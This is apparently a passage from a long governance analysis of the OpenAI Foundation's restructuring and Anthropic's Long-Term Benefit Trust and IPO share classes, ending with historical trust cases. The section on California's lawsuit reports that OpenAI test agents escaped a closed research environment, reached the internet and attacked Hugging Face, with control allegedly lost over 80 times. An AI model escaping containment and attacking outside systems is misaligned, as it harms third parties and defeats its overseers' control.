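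The memorandum mentions jobs and tax revenue in connection with the promise about headquarters. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) counts the promise among the concessions Bonta won, beside the protection of charitable assets. The promise also has a legal use, because California supervises out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets there, and a Foundation that moved everything elsewhere could weaken the attorney general's claim to oversee it.

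Other conditions are too vague to enforce easily. OpenAI promised to "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers. At least eight states have since sued it, alleging among other things that ChatGPT harms children. OpenAI says it has built protections for children and will keep improving them, which may be all the clause requires.

### Nine directors with two jobs

When the recapitalization closed, the Foundation had eight directors. All except Kolter also sat on the company's board, including Altman, D'Angelo and Taylor, who chairs both. In July 2026 two bank executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards. On September 9, Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board only. That brought the Foundation to eleven directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board.

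Christiano is a prominent researcher in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. He led that work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would also join the Safety and Security Committee and become a non-voting observer on the company's board. He kept his post as an adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will take no part in matters concerning OpenAI or in any evaluation of AI models.

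OpenAI had a year to appoint a second director who would serve only the Foundation. Delaware required at least two such directors, including Kolter, and Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies that. California's memorandum is less clear. It requires that "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter serve only on the nonprofit's board. "Current" could mean in office when the year ended, which fits Christiano. It could also mean in office when OpenAI signed, which would exclude him. OpenAI's own statement that a second director would "transition" to serving only the Foundation fits this second reading. Moving an existing director would have left six of the original eight on both the nonprofit and for-profit boards. OpenAI recruited Christiano instead, so seven remained on both.

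OpenAI says the Foundation and the company share directors to avoid "fragmented governance". The events of November 2023 give this reasoning some support, because the nonprofit's directors at the time knew too little about the company they controlled. Directors who also sit on the company's board should know more.

But Kolter and Christiano can attend the company's board meetings as observers, so they get much of the same information without owing a duty to the company's stockholders. OpenAI could have given every Foundation director that role and appointed other people to run the company. The remaining argument for shared directors is that separate boards might quarrel, but occasional quarrels are to be expected when one board's job is to restrain the company.

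The overlap matters most when the Foundation must approve something the company wants. Suppose the company's board, preparing for a public offering, proposes weaker Class N rights. The nine shared directors vote for the proposal at the company's meeting, then consider it again as directors of the Foundation. Approval takes six of the eleven votes, so Kolter and Christiano could be outvoted nine to two.

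The two separate directors could argue that the other nine have a conflict of interest and should abstain, which would leave the decision to the two of them. They could also tell the attorney general. In California they could probably sue, under the rule that let three trustees challenge the osteopathic college's board. The attorneys general could have made these steps less necessary by requiring the separate directors' consent for any change to the Class N rights. Instead, the memorandum requires shared directors to take yearly training on their duties to each board, provided by the company's own compliance officer and outside lawyers.

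### The critics' report card

In October 2026 critics of the deal published the *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy document that grades OpenAI on its first year under the memorandum. The *Report Card* argues that overlapping boards made it unrealistic to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit, and that the year's events proved this. Its count of directors matches OpenAI's announcements. It accepts that Christiano's appointment met the memorandum's minimum, but suggests that OpenAI made the appointment for publicity after a security scandal that summer.

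The timing fits that suggestion, but it also fits an ordinary search that ended seven weeks before the deadline. The Foundation said it chose Christiano because its governance is stronger "with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", and his record makes this explanation believable. A company interested only in publicity could have chosen a less demanding critic, though Christiano has just one of eleven votes.

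Its more serious charge concerns directors' outside investments, which evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit revealed. The critics say that about two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, D'Angelo and Brockman own stock. They also say Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion energy company that has discussed selling power to OpenAI. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company and OpenAI business partner. The critics put Altman's total stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion.

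Altman reportedly took no shares in OpenAI itself when it restructured, but these investments make that less reassuring. A director with no stake in OpenAI has less reason to raise its profits, but one who owns part of a supplier can gain when OpenAI spends more, even if the spending serves neither the mission nor the stockholders.

The critics call this "a pattern of self-dealing", but the investments alone don't prove that. A stake in a supplier creates a conflict of interest, and the legal questions are then whether the director disclosed it, whether he abstained, and whether the price was fair. A $20 billion purchase of chips could pass all three tests. The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to examine Altman's dealings, so some of the answers may become public.

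The memorandum does little about such contracts. It requires a conflict-of-interest policy and a majority of independent directors on the company's board, but that board decides who is independent. OpenAI lists both D'Angelo and Taylor as independent. Under the memorandum, an independent director must have no interest that "could compromise their judgment". A reasonable outsider might doubt that someone with stock in a major supplier, or the head of a partner company, meets that standard.

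The critics' claims about safety are weaker. They write that OpenAI has "since" removed safety from its mission and dismantled safety teams. OpenAI deleted "safely" from its tax return, but this did not change the purpose in the Foundation's certificate, which Delaware described in approving the deal as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI. The critics also name four teams that OpenAI dissolved over roughly two years. That pattern may still be worrying, but it began well before the memorandum and the deal, when OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024.

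The critics are also wrong that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and fund its Safety and Security Committee properly. It does entitle the Foundation to ask the company for employees, technology and other support without charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. This strengthens the critics' underlying complaint. A few part-time directors cannot inspect the work of a large AI company by themselves, but the Foundation could demand a full-time staff for them at any time. If the committee lacks one, it is because the Foundation has not insisted on it.

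### What the Foundation has done with its money

OpenAI says it pursues its mission through both its business and the Foundation. Taylor (2025) argues in *Built to benefit everyone* that commercial success increases the value of the Foundation's shares, which pay for charitable work. Taylor announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", or protection against harm that AI could do.

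The nonprofit had done little grantmaking before the recapitalization. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when the for-profit company took over most of the work. In 2024 it gave away $7.6 million and received $4,433 in contributions.

The foundation's giving has grown since then. In December 2025 it awarded $40.5 million to 208 community organizations, an average of about $195,000 each, to use as they chose. According to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, the foundation later added $9.5 million to complete the fund and promised another $50 million for 2026. In March 2026 it pledged to grant at least $1 billion over the following year, more than 130 times what it gave in 2024.

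It is also less than 1% of the $130 billion that its shares were worth at closing. The $25 billion commitment has no deadline, and at $1 billion a year it would take 25 years. Federal law requires most private foundations, which are usually funded by one donor, to pay out about 5% of their investment assets a year, which would be $6.5 billion on $130 billion. Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* why the Foundation still counts as a public charity, which is exempt from that rule.

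The Foundation has understandable reasons for starting slowly. In March it was still looking for an executive director, and its wealth is in the stock of a company that had not gone public. A public offering would make the stock easier to sell, and the Foundation could sell it without giving up any Class N votes. But if it expects the stock to rise, it has a reason to wait. A 1% fall in the price would cost it $1.3 billion, more than the year's pledge, so a decision that slows the company down would also reduce the money the Foundation has for grants.

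Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, argues that the nonprofit should be judged not only by money but equally by whether the product serves humanity as the founders intended. This is the right standard because the Foundation's purpose concerns AGI rather than philanthropy. The Foundation could give away $25 billion wisely and still fail in that purpose if the company it controls developed dangerous systems carelessly.

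### California's lawsuit

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a closed research environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

Bonta opened an investigation and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On November 16 he sued in San Francisco Superior Court. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unnamed parties whom the state may identify later, and refers to them together as "OpenAI".

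The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how closely it watched them. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

The complaint's caption cites two California laws and no charity statute. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other law lets public officials act against a public nuisance, which is a harm to a whole community or a large number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes one claim under each law. Both laws apply to ordinary companies such as Google, and the state argues that AI developers must act safely "like any business".

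Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks penalties of up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted the 80 incidents as 80 violations, the Foundation would owe at most $200,000. If it counted a million misled users, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. Any penalty on the Foundation would come out of charitable assets, which the attorney general also has a duty to protect. An order to change the company's conduct would therefore suit his two roles better than a large fine.

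OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that California's lawsuit appears to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general. But the state alleges in its complaint that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

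The point about other companies has some merit, since federal regulators have also demanded documents about safety incidents from Anthropic. But it is a better argument for suing more companies than for not suing OpenAI, which made promises to California that its rivals did not. In the memorandum, OpenAI promised to meet regularly with the attorney general's office and give it "timely information about its operations". If the state's account of the subpoenas is right, California may also have a claim for breach of that promise.

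The incident also exposes a weakness in the safety conditions. The committee can halt a release, but the model did its damage before release. The committee can also demand precautions while OpenAI is still developing a model, so its authority probably covered the July tests. However, its chair is entitled mainly to the information the company's directors receive. If the company did not know that its agents had escaped, the chair could not have learned of it from the directors.

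Bonta could still bring a claim under charity law. He reserved all his rights in the memorandum, which does not decide the parties' rights in any other case. Such a claim would have to concern the Foundation's directors rather than the company's engineers. The attack alone would not prove a breach, because a risky activity can go wrong even when directors oversee it with reasonable care. The state would need evidence of what the committee asked about testing before July, what answers it received, and whether anyone set safety aside to save money or time.

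## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust before and after the share offering

The OpenAI Foundation's control of its company rests partly on conditions that two attorneys general negotiated. Anthropic has no such agreement with a state, so the Long-Term Benefit Trust has only the powers that the company's documents give it. Anthropic rewrote some of those documents before its shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The trustees kept the right to elect a majority of the board, but they now share control of the deciding seat with a committee that the company's founders will probably dominate.

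### The design of 2023

Anthropic planned the trust from its first year. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company's 2021 investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would not elect a director until 2023. In the meantime, the company and outside lawyers looked for weaknesses in the plan, and the company then replaced the committee with a purpose trust. Five voting trustees run the trust. A Delaware trust institution serves as an additional, administrative trustee, mainly to ensure that Delaware law and courts apply.

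The trustees may have no financial interest in Anthropic. The company's board picked the original five after a year-long search. Among them were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organization, and Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors. They serve one-year terms, which makes them reconsider each other frequently, according to Morley and colleagues. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive before appointing anyone. The chief executive can therefore influence, but not veto, the choice of people who may later want to replace him.

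The trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three. The certificate of incorporation set the last step for May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Fundraising triggered the earlier date, and the trust gained the right to elect a majority in November 2024. Anthropic's reason for the delay was that young companies often work best with simple governance but need more checks as they mature and affect more outsiders.

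### The stockholders' override

The documents allowed three ways to change the trust's terms. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. Under the failsafe, a supermajority of stockholders could change the terms alone. The trust's designers defended the failsafe as a way to protect stockholders from the trustees. They made the required supermajority grow over time because the company would have more experience with the trust and its technology would be more powerful.

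Anthropic did not announce how large the supermajority had to be. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman objected that the company had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. He then bought the certificate from the state of Delaware and, in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024), published the thresholds for two votes, either of which would be enough.

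| Vote | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Three groups, each of which must approve | A majority of the founders' voting stock, of the Series A preferred stock (sold to early investors) and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' stock, 50% of the Series A and 75% of the other voting preferred |
| All voting stock together | 75% | 85% |

Neither vote counted the trust's own stock or non-voting shares. Under the thresholds that applied after November 2025, any two of the seven founders could have blocked the group vote if all seven held equal amounts of stock, since five would have had 71% and six would have had 86%. An amendment to the certificate also needed 75% of the directors, or four on a board of five, so at least two of the three directors elected by the trust would have had to agree to weaken the trust.

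Stein-Perlman later wrote that he tentatively considered the thresholds very reasonable. He still worried about the trust agreement, a separate document that Anthropic had not published. The certificate protects the share that the trust holds, but the agreement governs the people who vote it. If stockholders could rewrite the agreement, they might not need to amend the certificate to weaken the trust.

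According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, earlier versions of the certificate required approval from either the investors' director or 61% of the board for certain matters, which a confidential agreement listed. The trust's directors could not have acted alone on those matters with a majority of three out of five (60%) or four out of seven (57%). The version that Anthropic adopted shortly before the offering no longer contained this rule.

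### How quickly the seats were filled

The trust was slow to use its rights to elect directors. It was due to elect its first in September 2023, but Anthropic announced the election of Jay Kreps, a software executive, in May 2024. The trust had the right to elect a majority from November 2024, but Infobae's *Los fundadores de Anthropic piden quedarse con el 50% del voto* (2026) reports that its directors did not become a majority until April 2026, seventeen months later.

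That majority did not last long. By October 2026 the trust could fill four of the board's seven seats, but one of its four was vacant. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The other stockholders had elected Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi. If the directors split three to three, the chief executive could break the tie.

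The trust itself also had vacancies. Jason Matheny, one of the first trustees, left in December 2023 and Christiano left in April 2024. Some months later, Stein-Perlman complained that the trust had replaced neither of them. In October 2026 one of the five places was empty again, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Shah, the chair, was the only original trustee left. The other three trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

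The delay may be partly due to a careful search, since few people understand AI, have time to supervise a company and own none of its stock. But the trust has no vote through an unfilled seat, and three years is a long time in this industry. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. The October list supports this view, because none of the four people on it had made a career in AI safety research. Christiano had, but he left the trust within a year.

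### The structure in the 2026 prospectus

The first confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus left control with the trust, and a later draft added a special share giving the founders votes, according to a comparison of seven drafts in The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, describes five classes of common stock.

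| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust, one share | Elects and removes the Class T directors, a majority of the board | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders, one share | 50.1% on matters put to stockholders generally | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| A | The public, and existing holders including the founders | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
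| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None unless the law requires it | Same as Class A |

The final prospectus kept the founders' 50.1% and the trust's majority, according to Libnanews. Anthropic sold the shares at $83 each. Class A trading began on the Nasdaq on November 19, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The offering raised $81.3 billion, the most in history (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). Anthropic reserved up to a fifth of the shares for individual investors, according to Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026). Those investors cannot outvote the founders, however many shares they buy.

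Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides how to cast the Class F share, though some decisions need more. Dario Amodei therefore does not control the 50.1% by himself. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes generally divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if one founder had left and the other six split three to three while the Class A votes divided 60 to 40, the Class F votes would also divide 60 to 40, and the side with the Class A majority would win.

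The trust nominally elects four directors but can choose only three of them freely. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, which summarizes an Associated Press story, the trust nominates the seventh director but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders are expected to control that committee. Compared with just before the offering, the trust lost a seat it could fill alone, the founders gained one, and the investors lost their reserved seat.

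| Who decides | Seats in early October 2026 | Seats after the offering |
|---|---|---|
| The trust alone | 4 | 3 |
| The trust, with the nominating committee's consent | 0 | 1 |
| Common stockholders, among whom the founders hold most votes | 2 | 3 |
| Preferred investors | 1 | 0 |

Because the trust elects a majority of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the usual rule that only independent directors may sit on the nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee, KSL reports.

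The founders' special vote has no end date but can lapse. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. A founder can give away 98% of his or her stock and still count as eligible, so donating the 80% that each founder has pledged to charity would not trigger this process. Once the Class F share is gone, Class A holders will elect the directors whom the trust does not choose, and the board will split into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms. The trust would keep its seats, so its role would grow as the founders left.

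### Replacing the chief executive

If the trustees concluded that Dario Amodei was releasing models too early, they could not dismiss him themselves. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that, under the prospectus, they can only elect and remove Class T directors. The board hires and dismisses the chief executive, so the trustees would need the support of a majority of the directors.

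The trustees would start with the three directors they elect freely, and could replace any who refused. The outcome would then depend on the seventh director. The table assumes that the three directors the founders elect, including Amodei, all vote for him.

| Seventh director | If Amodei votes | If Amodei abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Sides with the trustees | 4–3, dismissed | 4–2, dismissed |
| Seat is empty | 3–3, stays | 3–2, dismissed |
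| Sides with the founders | 3–4, stays | 3–3, stays |

A motion to dismiss the chief executive needs more votes in favor than against, so a tie leaves him in office. If the seventh director sides with the founders, the trustees can remove that person only with the consent of Daniela Amodei's committee. Before the offering, the trustees could have replaced all four of their directors without anyone's consent. The consent rule therefore matters most in the dispute where the founders have the greatest personal interest.

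As OpenAI's directors found in 2023, winning the vote might not be enough. Anthropic's staff would have reasons to resist. Most existing stockholders cannot sell for up to 180 days after the offering, although employees could sell up to 10% of their shares from the first day. A crisis before the ban ends could wipe out gains that employees had not yet been able to collect. The other six founders would also still work at the company and keep the Class F share.

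The threat of losing funding would be weaker than it was at OpenAI. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and received about $79 billion from the offering. It has committed to spend $895 billion, mostly on computing, of which $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months. A new chief executive could make those twelve months of payments even if investors turned against the company. But the trustees would probably still lose unless the seventh director and a good part of the senior staff already agreed with them.

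### Ending the trust's powers

If the founders wanted to get rid of the trust, they could pass any ordinary stockholder resolution with their 50.1% of the general vote, but the trust's share has its own protections.

Amending the certificate is the founders' hardest route. The board must propose any amendment, and the trust's directors are a majority of the board. If the founders won over the seventh director, they would have four of the seven votes, but they would still need the trust's consent in a separate Class T vote. On loops's reading, the certificate in force just before the offering let stockholders convert the Class T share into ordinary stock only if the trust also consented.

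Stockholders might also be able to weaken the trust by amending the trust agreement. Morley and colleagues explained in 2023 that the agreement, the certificate and the main contracts shared one set of amendment procedures, including the failsafe. If stockholders can amend the agreement without the trustees, they could in principle end the trust or require the trustees to give up the share. The certificate's requirement of the trust's consent would then offer little protection, because stockholders could change the trustees' instructions. loops also concludes that any means of dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement.

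The founders' 50.1% of the vote is not a supermajority. If the old 85% threshold still applied and Class F votes counted toward it, the founders would also need about 70% of the Class A votes (34.9 of 49.9 points). At a 75% threshold, they would need about half. Their own Class A shares would supply some of these votes, but they would still have to persuade large outside investors.

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as giving the founders an easier way to overrule the trust, which he says they can do "with the employees." The filing's cover confirms that employees get their own class of stock with votes on certain matters, and Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company planned it as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Neither source lists those matters. Mowshowitz's reading fits the history, because the old group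 vote required approval from holders of preferred stock, which normally becomes common stock when a company goes public. Anthropic would have needed another group to replace those investors, and employees are an obvious choice.

That is a reason to think Mowshowitz is right, though it is not proof. He read the whole filing closely, and his claim is consistent with the failsafe that Anthropic has always acknowledged. But his summary does not give the majority each group needs, which matters a great deal. If a bare majority of employees could approve the change, the founders would only need to persuade people who work for them. If approval took 85%, a fairly small group of worried researchers could protect the trust by blocking the change.

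On his reading, the trust survives unless the staff side with the founders. The staff would then have a right to the power that OpenAI's staff took in 2023. This has some merit, since employees can see how the company behaves and some joined because of its mission. But they also own its stock, so a trust meant to be free of financial interest would depend on people with a financial stake in the company.

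### A bid for the company

If a buyer offered 40% more than the $2 trillion Anthropic was worth when trading opened, the premium would be $800 billion, and most public investors would want to accept.

The buyer might propose a merger. The board would have to approve it first, so the trust's four directors could block it. As directors of a PBC, they would not have to accept the highest price. If the board approved, the stockholders would vote, and the Class F share would decide the result whatever the public stockholders wanted. The merger would therefore need the support of both the founders and at least one of the trust's directors.

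The founders might favor a sale that the trustees thought dangerous. If the seventh director joined the founders, the three directors elected freely by the trust could not block it. The 2024 version of the certificate would have given the trust five days' notice before Anthropic sold or transferred stock carrying half the votes or more. That is enough time to replace a wavering director, but only in the seats that the trust controls alone.

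The buyer could also bypass the board with a tender offer, an invitation to stockholders to sell their shares directly. Even if it spent trillions of dollars to buy every Class A share, it would have a claim on profits but only 49.9% of the general vote, and it could not elect a single director against the founders' wishes. Hart and Zingales's polluting bidder therefore could not succeed here. Anthropic warns investors that the structure could make an unwanted merger or tender offer more difficult (UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*).

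This protection would outlast the founders in a weaker form. Without the Class F share, a buyer with most of the Class A stock could elect directors to the other seats, but the staggered terms would slow this down, and the trust would still choose a majority of the board.

### Public documents and the right to enforce

Anyone can buy Anthropic's certificate of incorporation from Delaware, and the prospectus and its seven drafts are on the federal securities regulator's website, but the trust agreement was still secret in October 2026. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a Wall Street Journal story published four days before the public filing, describes the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed. An agreement on investors' rights was also private. By contrast, anyone can read the conditions that bind the OpenAI Foundation, because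 California published its memorandum.

The trust agreement is secret, which makes the trust hard to judge from outside. The agreement sets out what stockholders can do to the trustees, so someone who reads only the certificate sees the stronger part of the protection. Stein-Perlman suggested, as a compromise, that Anthropic let someone he trusted read the agreement in confidence and report any serious concerns. Anthropic has good reason to accept if it wants credit for binding itself.

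Stein-Perlman at first feared that Anthropic and its large stockholders, who may enforce the agreement, could use this right to subvert the trust. Someone he consulted told him that the right was normal for Delaware trusts and mattered only if the trustees broke their own rules, though he had not verified this. Delaware's statute supports this reading.

But large investors would have little reason to sue if the trustees let the company release a dangerous model for money, because the investors would have gained from the breach. Anthropic could sue on the public's behalf, but its board would have to make that decision, and the trustees choose most of the board. The founders, who have owned stock since 2021, may well qualify as long-term holders. Among those who care about the mission, they are the most likely enforcers, but they would not sue the trustees for being too lenient with them.

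### Do the founders' votes protect the purpose?

Anthropic justifies the Class F share by arguing that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to the filing quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. They left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed united since. A trust that nobody else supports is fragile, as OpenAI's nonprofit board was in 2023. When friendly holders have a majority of the general votes, public investors cannot press Anthropic to choose profit over safety by electing hostile directors or backing a takeover bid. Dividing the vote among seven people is also safer than giving it to one.

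On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not give in to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The founders' control makes this promise easier to keep, because investors cannot remove him for keeping it, but does not make it binding. Until February 2026, Anthropic had a written commitment to pause, which the same leaders dropped.

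The founders would also still have a strong financial interest in the share price after fulfilling their charitable pledge. Each has roughly 242 million shares, including some options and similar awards, according to Financial Express, which cites the amended prospectus. At $83 a share, that is worth about $20 billion. After giving away 80%, each would keep about $4 billion.

Critics answer that the trust is supposed to check the founders too. A business ethics professor, in *What should I say publicly about accountability*, calls the trust the best remaining mechanism for holding founders and chief executives to their stated mission. The professor fears that founder control may in effect exceed the trust's power and wants Anthropic to keep the trust's full powers. The changes to the board support this concern. The founders gained a seat, and a committee that they will probably control must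 now consent to the trust's deciding director. These changes weren't needed to hold off outside investors, because the Class F share already does that. The trust could have kept four seats of its own without giving the public any more power.

Harvard scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, who worry about unelected guardians, prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's because a supermajority of investors can end the trust (Fortune, 2026). Their view makes sense if the main danger is that a small group will misuse its power in the name of a mission. But the Class F share also weakens the investors. An outside majority could no longer pass even an ordinary resolution against the founders, so the check that Fried and Reiter value now depends largely on the founders' consent.

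The founders' votes therefore protect the purpose from investors but not from the founders themselves. Whether this is a good arrangement depends on which group is more likely to abandon the purpose. So far the founders have shown more willingness to give up revenue than most investors would, so the arrangement may be sensible for a few years. But Anthropic expects AI to help build its own successors during those same years, and the trust will be at its strongest only after the founders have gone.

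## Historical cases of trustees, title and purpose

Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's restructured Foundation are too new to show what happens to this kind of control after the founders die, but older arrangements can. For more than six hundred years, beginning with English land, people have held title to property meant for others.

### Land held by friends

In most of medieval England a landowner could not leave land by will. It passed to the eldest son, and if he was a child, the lord from whom the family held the land could take it over and keep the profits until the son came of age. If a manor brought in £40 a year and its owner died leaving a son of eleven, the lord would collect about £400 before the boy turned twenty-one, and could also sell the right to arrange his marriage.

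Landowners avoided this by conveying their land to several friends, who promised to hold it "to the use of" the owner and his family. The friends owned the land jointly, so when one died, the survivors owned all of it and nobody inherited. As long as they added new friends from time to time, the land never passed to a child heir. The owner could also tell the friends whom to give the land to after his death, which worked much like a will. The practice was common by about 1375.

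The friends might keep the rents for themselves. Common-law judges considered only who had received the land in the public ceremony that transferred it, and the friends had. A plaintiff also had to start a case with one of a fixed set of writs, each for a particular kind of claim, and no writ covered a promise to hold land for someone else's benefit. A family that stayed in its own house lived there by the friends' permission, and the friends could sue to evict them.

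Cheated families therefore petitioned the chancellor, the king's chief minister and usually a bishop, who heard cases in which the ordinary courts offered no remedy. The chancellor accepted that the friends owned the land, but he summoned them, questioned them under oath about what they had promised, and jailed them if they refused to keep the promise. By the middle of the fifteenth century his court, the Chancery, did this routinely. It also enforced the use against a friend's heirs and against a buyer who had known about it. But a buyer who paid a fair price without knowing about the use kept the land, and the family could only seek money from the dishonest friend.

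The king lost more from uses than anyone, because he was lord over the greatest landowners and had no lord of his own. In 1536 Henry VIII got Parliament to pass the Statute of Uses. When friends held land for the use of a family member, the statute made the family member the legal owner, which restored the lord's claims and ended the power to leave land by will. Landowners resented this so much that Parliament restored most of that power in 1540. The statute did not apply to leases, or to holders with active duties such as collecting and paying out rents, and in the seventeenth century the Chancery began to enforce a second use that lawyers had added on top of the first. The modern trust developed from these exceptions.

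The arrangement failed in 1536 because someone who could change the law was losing money from it, even though the friends had kept their promises and the families had not agreed to any change. The argument's fifth premise concerns this risk of a change in the law.

When land was held for the poor of a parish or the repair of a bridge, no family would petition the chancellor if the holders kept the income. The Statute of Charitable Uses (1601) let him send commissioners into a county to question witnesses before a jury and order the holders to return the property to its proper use. Its preamble listed charitable purposes, including relief of the aged and poor, schools, bridges and highways, and judges relied on that list for centuries to decide what was charitable. The commissions fell out of use in the eighteenth century, and lawsuits by the attorney general replaced them.

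### The Bishop Estate

Princess Bernice Pauahi Bishop, a descendant of Hawaii's first king, died in 1884 and left about 9% of the islands' land in trust to build and maintain the Kamehameha Schools. Her will named five trustees and asked the justices of Hawaii's Supreme Court to choose their successors. By the 1990s the estate was worth perhaps $10 billion, which made it one of the richest charities in the United States.

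By then the justices had appointed a former president of the state Senate and a former speaker of the state House as trustees, and each of the five trustees was receiving more than $800,000 a year. Some trustees had invested their own money in a gas venture alongside the estate. In 1995 the trustees ended outreach programs that had served thousands of Hawaiians who were not enrolled at the main campus. A court-appointed reviewer later found that the trustees had set aside about $350 million of income they could have spent on education.

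The trustees had some success as investors. They had put about $500 million into Goldman Sachs, and the estate made a very large profit when the bank went public in May 1999. But the princess had asked for schools, and a growing fund serves that purpose only if the trustees eventually spend it on pupils.

Teachers, parents and former students marched in protest in May 1997. On August 9 the *Honolulu Star-Bulletin* published "Broken Trust", an essay by a federal judge, a retired state judge, a priest, a former principal of the schools and a law professor, Randall Roth. They accused the trustees of mismanagement and criticized the way the justices chose them. Within days Hawaii's governor told the attorney general, Margery Bronster, to investigate, and in December four of the five justices announced that they would no longer appoint trustees.

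Removing the trustees took nearly two years. Bronster went to court, and on April 28, 1999 the state Senate refused by 14 votes to 11 to give her a second term. The IRS had more leverage, because it threatened to revoke the estate's tax exemption unless the trustees left. On May 6 a judge permanently removed one trustee, Lokelani Lindsey, in a case that two of her fellow trustees had brought. The next day another judge temporarily removed her and three others and accepted the fifth trustee's offer to step aside. By the end of the year all five had left permanently.

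Hawaii had every enforcer the law provides for a charity. The attorney general could sue, a court reviewed the accounts, and the trustees could sue each other, but for years none of these checks stopped the trustees. Attorney General Bronster then lost her job for pursuing a politically powerful charity, and the decisive threat came from a federal agency outside island politics. The case supports the fourth premise only in that someone eventually enforced the duty.

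### The Hershey Trust

Milton Hershey, the chocolate manufacturer, and his wife Catherine set up a trust in 1909 for a boarding school for poor orphan boys in Hershey, Pennsylvania. In 1918 he gave the trust his stock in the chocolate company, then worth about $60 million. The Hershey Trust Company manages the property for the school.

By 1963 the income far exceeded what the school was spending. The trustees asked the local court to apply cy pres so that they could give $50 million to Pennsylvania State University for a medical center in Hershey. The attorney general agreed, nobody opposed the request in court, and the judge approved it.

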